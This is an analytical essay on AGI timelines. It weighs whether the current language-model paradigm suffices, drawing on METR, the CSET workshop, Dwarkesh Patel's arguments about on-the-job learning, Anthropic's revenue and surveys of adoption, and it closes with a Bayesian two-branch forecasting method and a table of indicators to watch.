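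Models do much better on more clearly specified work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates were about 20% in 2024 and that models had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

AI models are clearly better at engineering than at judgement, as both views predicted for this stage. The Kirgis study would be stronger evidence for the new-paradigm view if later models kept failing in the same way while their engineering improved. The sufficiency view predicts that authors will start accepting AI-run studies within a few model generations.

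### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In a toy model of this loop, each unit of progress leads to r units of extra progress through faster research, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the gains shrink each round and add up to 1/(1 − r) units, including the first. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the toy model, this puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds only 11% to 25% to the progress people would have made anyway. Noahpinion's summary of his reasons, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, includes OpenAI's data on how short the automated tasks are and the growing amounts of money and computing that each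 gain requires. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. They estimate that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

Naam also argued that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating. METR's later report on Anthropic weakens that part of his case, though it concerns only one company and a single year. The diminishing returns could still be real, because growth can accelerate for a while and then slow down once the easy improvements are gone.

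AGI could arrive within ten years without a runaway loop. If the current paradigm would have reached AGI in sixteen years at the old pace, research that stayed twice as fast would get there in eight. But if the current paradigm has a ceiling below AGI, faster research only reaches that ceiling sooner. One sceptic has described how language models might automate all language-model research and still hit such a ceiling. Most improvements to these models can be checked by whether prediction error falls or benchmark scores rise, so language models could find them by trial and error. The resulting systems might be superb at familiar tasks but still unable to come up with a new idea. So even complete automation of research within the current paradigm would not prove the sufficiency view.

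The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research closely resembles the kind of mathematics that models are now good at, where great persistence works well because there are so many easy gains. Models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to reportedly solving a Millennium Prize problem, and he expects a similarly sudden change in AI research. The comparison seems right for improvements that a benchmark can score within a day, but it is much less convincing for a new paradigm, especially if Byrnes is right that nothing would show up on a benchmark for years.

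### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The participants in the CSET workshop mostly agreed that AI companies would use more AI in their research. They disagreed about what would follow, and often talked past each other because they had different models of the process in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- AI automates more and more of the research, each improvement helps with the next, and capabilities explode.
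- AI automates more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going, and capabilities level off.
- AI automates some activities and people remain the bottleneck in others, as in Amdahl's law.
- As AI takes over the old tasks, people keep finding that progress requires new kinds of contribution, so research may move very fast but still needs them.

The 26% figure from Anthropic's index fits all four. The workshop concluded that new data on automation may not be enough to choose between fast and slow forecasts, because each side can explain results that seem to contradict its forecast. In one example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress takes this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer, and predicts that performance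 will jump once that software improves.

People also disagree about what a rising share of automated tasks means. Those who think the remaining tasks are similar to the ones already automated see acceleration. Those who think AI has started with the tasks that are easiest to describe and check see only faster progress towards a limit. As long as research hasn't reached a limit, the data can't show whether one exists.

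The difficulty is worse for judgement than for engineering. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research in four levels, from lowest to highest: software engineering, running experiments, proposing experiments, and setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Evidence about those levels may also appear only shortly before AI automates everything, too late to help with a ten-year forecast. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long models take to move from one level to the next.

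Still, data can change people's estimates of the pace. Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Many readers shortened their timelines after the report because they learned that AI assistance helps more than they had thought. Whether the current paradigm can reach AGI is a separate question. A person could shorten their timelines a lot on this evidence and assign the extra probability of early AGI to a new paradigm that language models help to find.

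Some of the indicators that Toner and colleagues propose would be better evidence on that question than total output is. One is the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. If AI systems began to earn first authorship for new training methods, and not just for faster code, it would be hard to argue that people must supply all the important ideas. Another is how much computing power a company gives to experiments that AI designed. Computing power is expensive, so this would show how far the company's leaders trust the models' judgement. If people instead kept having to take on new kinds of research work as AI absorbed the old, that would suggest AI still lacked something.

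A system that automated all of AI research might still not be AGI, because AGI also requires learning other kinds of work. *[Subtitle.] Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of them, which comes only from slow, difficult contact with the real world. Some people at the CSET workshop similarly expected developers to need expensive data from each new field. Others found it self-evident that a system so good at AI research would succeed at most other things. Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to sample efficiency and to how much a field depends on trial and error. A system that learned new tasks from a few examples could spread quickly from AI research to other fields, at least those where experiments don't take months.

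## What the automation of other work shows

Most employers can't shape a model to suit their work as AI companies can, and their work is often harder to specify and check. If the current paradigm is close to AGI, employers should still be able to hand much of this work over to models. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that they couldn't, because the models couldn't learn a job.

### Patel's argument

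Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025 that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own office, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated their work five out of ten. A new employee might start at that level too, but would then improve. The models improved only within a session, after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, and lost what they had learned when it ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

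*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* applies the point to the laboratories' spending. The laboratories pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments, in which a model is rewarded for tasks such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them in these skills one by one is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

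Patel argued that firms were slow to adopt AI because the models couldn't do the jobs. He called the usual explanation, that new technology takes time to spread, "cope". Companies hire people all the time, he said, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad and a bad hire is expensive. A model that could learn like a person would be easier to take on, because it could read a firm's files and messages in minutes, and once one copy had done the job well, the firm could start as many more as it liked. He also borrowed an example from Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately.

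### Skills trained in advance

The laboratories' spending is the weaker evidence. A laboratory that expected a humanlike learner in two years would still buy a $1 million practice environment if it would bring in $3 million of extra sales within a year.

The environments might also lead to such a learner. Patel himself describes this bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from mid-2026. Training on millions of checkable tasks might produce general problem-solving skill, including the ability to pick things up from context. The training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If an employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps six months of experience will one day fit in a context window. Dario Amodei argued similarly when Patel interviewed him in February. He said that models generalise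 well beyond the tasks they train on, and that in-context learning falls somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026).

Models might not need to learn like people if developers could train them to do most of what office work requires. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel that he expected white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on them was easy enough to collect. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he thinks it wouldn't be worth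 building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A job contains hundreds of these tasks, and they change from day to day.

But AI could make such pipelines much cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on the essay, imagines tens of thousands of copies of a model that identify a skill they lack, build environments to practise it and train on the results. They might need a thousand times as much experience as a person and still learn the skill sooner, because they would gather experience in parallel. He concedes that they couldn't learn to win a war this way, because they couldn't practise in a thousand wars at once.

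Ryan Greenblatt doubts that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. In 2025, he thought that something other than poor learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks.

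Patel argues in a 2026 essay that much work can't be replayed, which is a good answer to Kokotajlo. Models have been slow to learn to use a computer, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. He thinks one underrated reason is that a thousand agents can't practise at the same shop's checkout without being blocked. Developers can get round this by copying common websites, but they can't copy an election, a court case or a new business, where the result may take months or years to arrive. Patel says it is an open question whether skills from replayable tasks carry over to such work. This version of the argument is also easier to test, because it predicts that automation will come first where practice is easy to repeat, however much other work is worth.

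### Why firms might be slow

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is the best-known defender of the explanation that Patel rejects. He wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, and in his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His team studies what matters besides capability when an organisation deploys an AI system.

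Liability is an obvious obstacle to automation. An accountancy firm answers for a wrong tax return whether a person or a program prepared it, so it may want years of evidence before it stops checking the program's work. A hospital has to fit any new tool into its records system and privacy rules. People also keep working in the way they know. The comparison with immigrants leaves out much of this, because an immigrant can hold a licence, sign a contract and take responsibility for a mistake, and employers already know how to supervise a person.

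But none of this explains why Patel still hired people for his own office, even though he wanted the tools to work and didn't need anyone's permission to use them.

### A year of rapid sales

In December 2025 Patel wrote that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower than it would be if their models could do knowledge work as people do. Anthropic has since published its accounts, which allow the same comparison for one company. Its filing for a stock-market listing puts the value of knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That is about 8,700 times Anthropic's revenue that year, which was $4.6 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's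 revenue was about $17 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). At that rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, and the ratio would fall to about 590.

Patel expected the laboratories to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and Anthropic is now well on the way. It has not done this by selling far below cost, since its operating loss was only 4% of revenue. The $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026 in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) comes almost entirely from an accounting charge that grew with the company's valuation.

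The rest of the gap is hard to interpret, because revenue depends on price as well as how much work the models do. If AI companies charged $1 for every task that now costs $100 in wages, their models could take over all $40 trillion of knowledge work and bring in only $400 billion.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 15 times its quarterly average for 2025. Liability law and office habits can't have changed nearly that much in a year, but the models improved a great deal. This supports Patel's claim that revenue was low in 2025 because the models lacked an ability. But it counts against his view of which ability they lacked, since the models that firms bought in 2026 still had fixed weights, and ordinary improvement within the current paradigm was enough to sell far more of them.

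Some of the growth may have come from customers getting used to the product or leaving a competitor. The Tribune reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Better models and growing familiarity could both explain that increase. The growth has also slowed, from a factor of about 2.5 between the first and second quarters to about 1.5 between the second and third.

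Big companies, at least, no longer refuse to use the models. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in a year, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). That is a tiny sum for a company of that size, roughly the cost of one skilled employee. Only about 250 customers of any kind spent $10 million or more.

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows a much slower spread. The share that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% about eleven months later, according to the bureau's figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Anthropic's sales therefore grew mostly because its customers used the models more heavily, and much less because new kinds of firm started using AI.

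Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. (The highest figure a year earlier was about 13%, but the Bureau then asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and now it asks about any business function.) This is only weak evidence against bureaucracy being the main obstacle. Small firms might be expected to lead if it were, but a large firm counts as a user if a single department uses AI.

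### More activity than results

Surveys of firms show less benefit from AI than the sales figures suggest. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms were actively using AI, yet nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. The paper came out early in 2026, so it doesn't cover the year's better models.

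Software is a better place to look, because programmers can often start using a new tool by themselves. A study by He and colleagues found that developers at one firm made 2.09 times as many code submissions with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Amdahl's law could account for the difference. Making coding 2.8 times faster, with nothing else changed, would raise releases by 30% if coding had taken up about 36% of the work. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for a shortfall among people who already use AI heavily, though their firms' approval procedures may contribute. The flat downloads could have a different cause, since faster coding doesn't make users want more software.

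### Separating missing ability from slow adoption

New firms have no old software to replace and no existing departments to protect, so if institutions and habit cause most of the delay, these firms should use much more AI than old ones and need far fewer people for the same output. Yotzov and colleagues found higher usage in younger firms, but output per worker would also have to differ to properly support the adoption-lag explanation.

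Small firms run by their owners come close to this test, because the owners have few committees to persuade. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses. It found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully built it into their core operations, and 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. These owners aren't typical of small businesses, however. A lack of know-how may also be part of the obstacle, since 77% of all respondents said they would benefit from more training and resources.

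Researchers can also put AI directly in charge of real work, so that mistakes such as ordering the wrong stock can't be blamed on employers' slow adoption. Wiblin (2026) describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events. Wiblin says that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and he counts the gap between their performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

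The most direct test of Patel's diagnosis is to compare how much human workers and AI systems improve between their first month and their sixth. Suppose a new video editor produces 10 usable clips a week in her first month and 18 in her sixth, while an AI system goes from 14 to 15. A firm that looked only at the first month would prefer the AI. If many firms gave AI systems real responsibility and kept seeing this little improvement, the missing ability would be learning. If the systems improved as she did but most firms still wouldn't try them, the problem would be adoption.

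The firm would have to keep the same underlying model for all six months, because a new release would raise the score even if the system had learned nothing on the job. The score would also rise as staff got better at writing instructions. To check for that, the firm could give the system and its accumulated notes to a manager who had never used it and see whether the improvement remained.

### What Patel thinks now

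In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI system would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Kokotajlo gave even odds of that kind of learning by the end of 2028, because he expected automated AI research to speed up the search for it.

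Patel has since accepted much of Kokotajlo's reasoning. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI systems to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He also reverses an argument from December 2025, when he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. He changed his mind largely because he thinks AI research resembles the recent mathematics. He adds that laboratories mostly need methods that work, whether or not a theory explains them.

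In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel still says that today's models are less productive because they are weak at learning. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't be his video editor. He expects AI researchers to overcome that weakness, and suggests they could measure progress by, for example, how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. If they overcame it by finding a different central learning method, his new forecast would come true through a new paradigm.

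## How to put probabilities on the two views

Someone can share Patel's new forecast of when AGI will arrive without having a view on how, or be sure that language models will lead to AGI without having a date in mind. Forecasting both requires three estimates: how likely the current paradigm is to be enough, how soon AGI would come if it is, and how soon it would come if it isn't.

### Two branches

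Let S be the claim that the current paradigm suffices, meaning that it would reach AGI eventually if people kept paying for it. S contains no date. The chance of AGI by a given year is then

P(AGI) = P(S) × P(AGI if S) + P(not S) × P(AGI if not S)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the method. A forecaster gives S a credence of 50% and fills in the rest like this:

| | Credence | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2035 |
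|---|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm suffices | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| It doesn't suffice | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Total chance of AGI | | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Current paradigm's share of that total | | 89% | 74% |

She thinks there is a 50% chance that the current paradigm is enough. But if AGI comes by 2030, she is 89% confident that it will have come from the current paradigm, because she thinks a new one is much less likely to produce AGI that early. The two estimates are consistent because the second applies only if AGI comes by 2030.

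A sceptic who gives S only 30% and keeps the other figures should still expect the current paradigm to account for 77% of the chance of AGI by 2030 and 55% of the chance by 2035.

These shares are slightly too high, because a new paradigm might produce AGI first even if the current one would eventually have done so. If that happened in a tenth of the cases where S is true and AGI arrives by 2035, the current paradigm's share would fall from 74% to 66%.

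The 25% probability of a new paradigm by 2035 is in the middle of the earlier range. The Lindy estimate gave 36% within ten years, and a slower starting rate gave 13%.

Another way to forecast is to list every step that AGI requires and multiply the probabilities. One forecast did this for AGI that could do most human work cheaply by 2043. Its estimates ranged from 16% to 95%, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, and their product was 0.4%. The multiplication is valid if every step is necessary. But ten steps at 60% each multiply to just 0.6%, so including one or two avoidable steps can make AGI look far less likely than it is. A forecast with two branches is less prone to this mistake, though each of its probabilities is hard to estimate.

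*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by some of the forecasters behind AI 2027, uses a related mixture. Each forecaster gives weights to three methods of estimating when AI will automate coding, and a model combines the results. They also find that events are moving at about 70–90% of the speed that AI 2027 predicted. At that speed, something the scenario expected after three years would take about 3.3 to 4.3 years. A record like this helps to set the dates in the S branch, but it doesn't help much in estimating the probability of S.

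### If 2030 passes without AGI

Suppose 2030 ends and there is no AGI. Our forecaster gave that a 60% chance if S is true and a 95% chance if it is false. Her new credence in S is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39.

Her chance of AGI in the following five years would be 32%, and the current paradigm would supply 60% of it.

The size of the drop depends on how early the forecaster expected AGI if S were true, as Abram Demski noted in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If she had given AGI by 2030 an 80% chance under S, her credence in S would fall to 17%. If she had given it a 10% chance, her credence would hardly change, ending at 49%.

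Benson-Tilsen asked why Demski's yearly probability should change so much after 2030. He contrasted it with an urn that gives a 10% chance of drawing a winning ball every year. Someone who knows what is in the urn learns nothing about the next draw from a failed one. But nobody knows whether language models can lead to AGI, so each year without it should make people a little more doubtful that they can.

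A commenter on Steven Byrnes's scenario of a sudden leap to superintelligence proposed a deadline of 2030–2032, because growth in computing has to slow around then and easily available training text will be running out. If language models haven't fully automated AI research by then, the commenter would update hugely towards needing a new paradigm. With the figures above, the update would be moderate. It would be huge only for someone who had been fairly sure that a sufficient paradigm would succeed by the deadline. Even if S is true, money or electricity could run short first.

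AGI might also arrive at nearly the same time in both branches. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander expects that a new paradigm would quickly take over if language models stalled. If he is right, extrapolating from language models could give roughly the right date even if something else reaches AGI. Whether S is true would then make little difference to the date, so an uneventful 2030 would be weak evidence about S.

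### Learning from one result

It is easiest to update on a single result using odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if S is true, divided by its probability if S is false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A credence of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A second, independent result with the same ratio raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

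Results in AI are often not independent. Suppose a model does well on a set of mathematics problems and then on a set of unfamiliar games, and each success, taken alone, had a 60% chance if S is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the same new training trick could help with both, the first success makes the second more likely whether or not S is true, raising its chance to perhaps 80% if S is true and 70% if it is false. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14, and the two together raise the credence in S from 50% to 63%. GPT-6 Astra's scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 should be treated more like this than like two independent results, because one model produced both.

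Results that a forecaster expected don't change her credence much. If she thinks METR's trend has a 90% chance of lasting another year under S and an 80% chance otherwise, seeing it last raises her credence in S from 50% to 53%, and seeing it break lowers it to 33%. So a sceptic who expected several years of good results can reasonably change her mind very little when they arrive.

Some evidence is mostly about speed. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before could reasonably raise the chance of AGI by 2030, say from 40% to 50% if S is true and from 5% to 10% if it isn't. The overall chance would then rise from 22.5% to 30%, while the probability of S stayed at 50%.

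### Why the inputs are hard to fix

Both views predict much the same near future, which makes it hard to find evidence that favours one over the other. One defender of short timelines imagined that GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average person at innovation, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. In that case, none of them would have produced a notable invention, even though each was better than the last. The sceptic in that exchange thought that a language model solves a problem by finding the closest template in a huge collection and filling in the details. A growing collection would also raise test scores every year, so higher scores would not settle their argument. The CSET workshop reached a similar conclusion about data on automation.

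The definition of AGI also affects the inputs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too strict and too loose, because it requires robotics, which is lagging, but not long-horizon agency or new scientific insights. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, or it could do those jobs and fail the definition because it lacks robotics. A date from Metaculus therefore needs adjustment before it fits either branch.

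The boundary between paradigms matters at least as much. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, a very small market that uses play money, gave these probabilities:

- 7% that transformers are enough as they are;
- 50% that they need breakthroughs but remain central;
- 5% that another kind of large foundation model takes over;
- 38% that AGI needs a paradigm shift.

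This market can be read as giving the current paradigm 7%, 57% or 62%. It has so few traders that the figures mean little, but larger surveys are just as ambiguous when they don't offer the middle options.

"Not S" is also hard to use because it doesn't describe one theory. For example, suppose (with invented figures) that under S there is a 60% chance that by 2030 a language model invents a mathematical concept that mathematicians widely adopt. If S is false because Benson-Tilsen is right about the missing ability, the chance might be 5%. If S is false because Yann LeCun is right that language models don't understand the physical world, it might be 40%, since most mathematics doesn't require that understanding. The likelihood ratio in favor of S is then 12 against Benson-Tilsen's theory, 1.5 against LeCun's, and 2.7 if the two theories get equal weight. Such a concept would therefore be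 strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's theory but only weak evidence against LeCun's.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Carlini (2025) still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth in language models, but admitted that he had no idea what. He had once thought, wrongly, that predicting the next word could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He argues that physics explains why a taller tower or a hot-air balloon will never reach the moon, but no comparable law is known for language models. He still has doubts because he generally expects anything scaled across many orders of magnitude to run into unforeseen trouble. That is a sensible reason not to put S at 95%, but it doesn't help us decide which results should lower S further.

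People also pick up their estimates from one another. Demski admits that his median shifts depending on whom he spends time with, and the same is probably true of many forecasters who have never checked. A good argument should change someone's mind when they first hear it, but not much more when another friend repeats it.

A person's stated probability may not match what they believe. In 2016 Demski privately gave a 50% chance that deep learning was the right paradigm for AGI, because he couldn't do better than a coin flip. If it was the right paradigm, he expected language-based AGI to come first. When language models arrived, he was surprised and confused, and concluded that his real probability had been much lower. Anyone who gives S a 50% chance can try a similar check by imagining a specific headline in which language models clearly succeed and another in which they clearly fail, then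 asking whether one would be much more surprising.

### Stated credences

One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's scenario estimated that, if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will have basically scaled to AGI, or at least to full automation of AI research. The participant included models that start as language models and then get reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

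This 65% corresponds to the 74% in the worked example, not the 50%. A forecaster who uses the example's chances of 70% and 25% by 2035 and arrives at 65% must give S a probability of only 40%. So someone could hold this view, which sounds favourable to language models, and still think the current paradigm will probably fall short.

The best-known survey on the sceptical side comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% of respondents thought adding more computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The survey's own wording, "scaling up current AI approaches", is broader in that it isn't limited to language models. Neither wording mentions ordinary improvements such as better memory or weight updates. A respondent who expected a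 language model with continual learning to reach AGI could easily have answered "unlikely", even though such a model counts as the current paradigm under the convention adopted at the start.

The survey's weight also depends on who answered it. According to AAAI (2025), about 20% of the 475 respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

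Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That is close to Gary Marcus's position and far from the sufficiency view. The survey shows that many academic researchers doubted scale alone was enough, but they answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and the question had no deadline. I would treat the survey as a reason to avoid a very high credence in S, but not as grounds for setting that credence at 24%.

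The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for AGI but does not split them by paradigm. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel of experts for the probability that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. If it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, had a median of 2047.

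Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about 20% by 2039, though this is rough because the two medians come from separate questions. That is far below the 47.5% by 2035 in the worked example, partly because the definition is demanding. The definition also measures performance on existing tasks and doesn't mention learning new ones.

Some evidence suggests that the panel's experts underestimate how fast AI will progress. They predicted that the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos before the survey had closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but getting from about three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which is six to ten months at the doubling times METR has measured. A forecaster who trusts the panel on AGI should probably move its dates earlier, but not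 by the same proportion, because a missing ability could delay AGI without slowing progress on METR's tasks.

Forecasts about transformers are less directly relevant than they look. The probability on Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* was 51% in one snapshot and 44% in another. The market counts a network as a transformer if it combines information from different parts of the input mainly through attention. So a transformer that learned entirely from its own experience would count as "yes" even though its central learning method would be new, and a language model with a different architecture would count as "no" even if its training were entirely familiar. The market also becomes void if there is no AGI by 2049, so its probability assumes that AGI arrives by then.

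Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) shows a 94% chance that such architectures would still lead language modelling in December 2025, and a related question shows 98% for the start of 2027. Forecasters can be nearly certain which architecture will be best next year and still have no idea whether it will ever reach AGI.

### Broad timelines

With inputs this uncertain, it may be a mistake to argue for either short or long timelines. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends spreading probability over a wide range of dates instead. He points out that well-informed people still disagree after years of discussion. Someone with a narrow range of dates would have to think their peers very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, which presumably happens about half the time. Ord adds that many of the people who disagree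 have broad distributions themselves.

"Four years" would be a poor summary of Kokotajlo's forecast, which is spread widely even though many people think of him as predicting AGI in 2027. The distribution Ord reproduces, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. The chance is 28% in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still.

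Panel data support Ord's point that there are two sources of uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. If variation means variance, then

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their means.

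When the two parts are equal, the combined distribution has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.4, times that of a typical expert. Copying one expert's range will therefore usually give a range that is too narrow.

But some of the variation comes from forecasting different events rather than from disagreement about the world. Ord, for example, compares Dario Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things with the forecaster Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for full automation of remote work. Experts also read the same papers and can all make the same mistake, in which case averaging their forecasts won't correct it. The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons may be an example.

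Broad distributions can also differ on the most important number, which is how much probability they put on the next few years. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for it is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance within five years. Kokotajlo's distribution is broad too, but it has half its probability by 2030, though for a somewhat different event. Benson-Tilsen says that an uninformed forecaster should spread probability over a long period, which leaves little for any particular five years. Ord is right that people should stop treating one year as a prediction, but they still need an argument for how much probability to put on the next few years.

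The two branches provide part of that argument by separating cases that a single broad curve combines. In the worked example, there is a 52.5% chance that AGI arrives after 2035 or never, and 71% of that probability comes from cases where the current paradigm isn't enough. The probability of earlier arrival comes mostly from cases where language models succeed. A forecaster who keeps the branches separate knows which part of the forecast to change when language models do well or badly.

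### Indicators to watch

Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to admit error if models cross it. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written before the public release of o3, does something similar for the speed of progress. It describes the slowest and fastest scenarios he could defend, then lists indicators that people outside the laboratories could observe. Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including new jobs. Even in the fast scenario, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

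Events have not followed either scenario closely. In the slow scenario, reasoning models would improve mainly on neat tasks with definite answers, and AI would only about double the speed of researchers looking for breakthroughs. Both of these look quite like 2026, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right. But models would also struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours, and METR's time horizons passed that point long ago. In the fast scenario, there would be one or more breakthroughs a year on the scale of reasoning models, probably including continual learning. There are prototypes of continual learning, but nothing yet clearly qualifies as a breakthrough on that scale.

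Newman's indicators separate fast progress from slow progress, so some of them are weak evidence about which paradigm will lead to AGI. For example, a collapse in data-centre spending would delay AGI from either paradigm, and firms may be slow to adopt a system that is already capable. The table has updated versions of the indicators that do bear on the paradigm, and adds tests of new concepts and unfamiliar formats.

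| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Would favour the sufficiency view | Would favour the view that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that no program can check | Excellent mathematics, weaker judgement | Judged work improves about as fast as checkable work | The gap keeps growing for years |
| Length of real tasks done unaided | OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks of two to four hours | Real-world horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons | Benchmark horizons grow much faster |
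| Learning a job over six months | No clear comparison with human newcomers | The same base model keeps improving as long as the people do | It levels off within weeks |
| First scores on a new test format | ARC-AGI-3 scores began near zero and neared 100% within eight months | The next format starts with high scores | Every new format starts near zero until developers can train for it |
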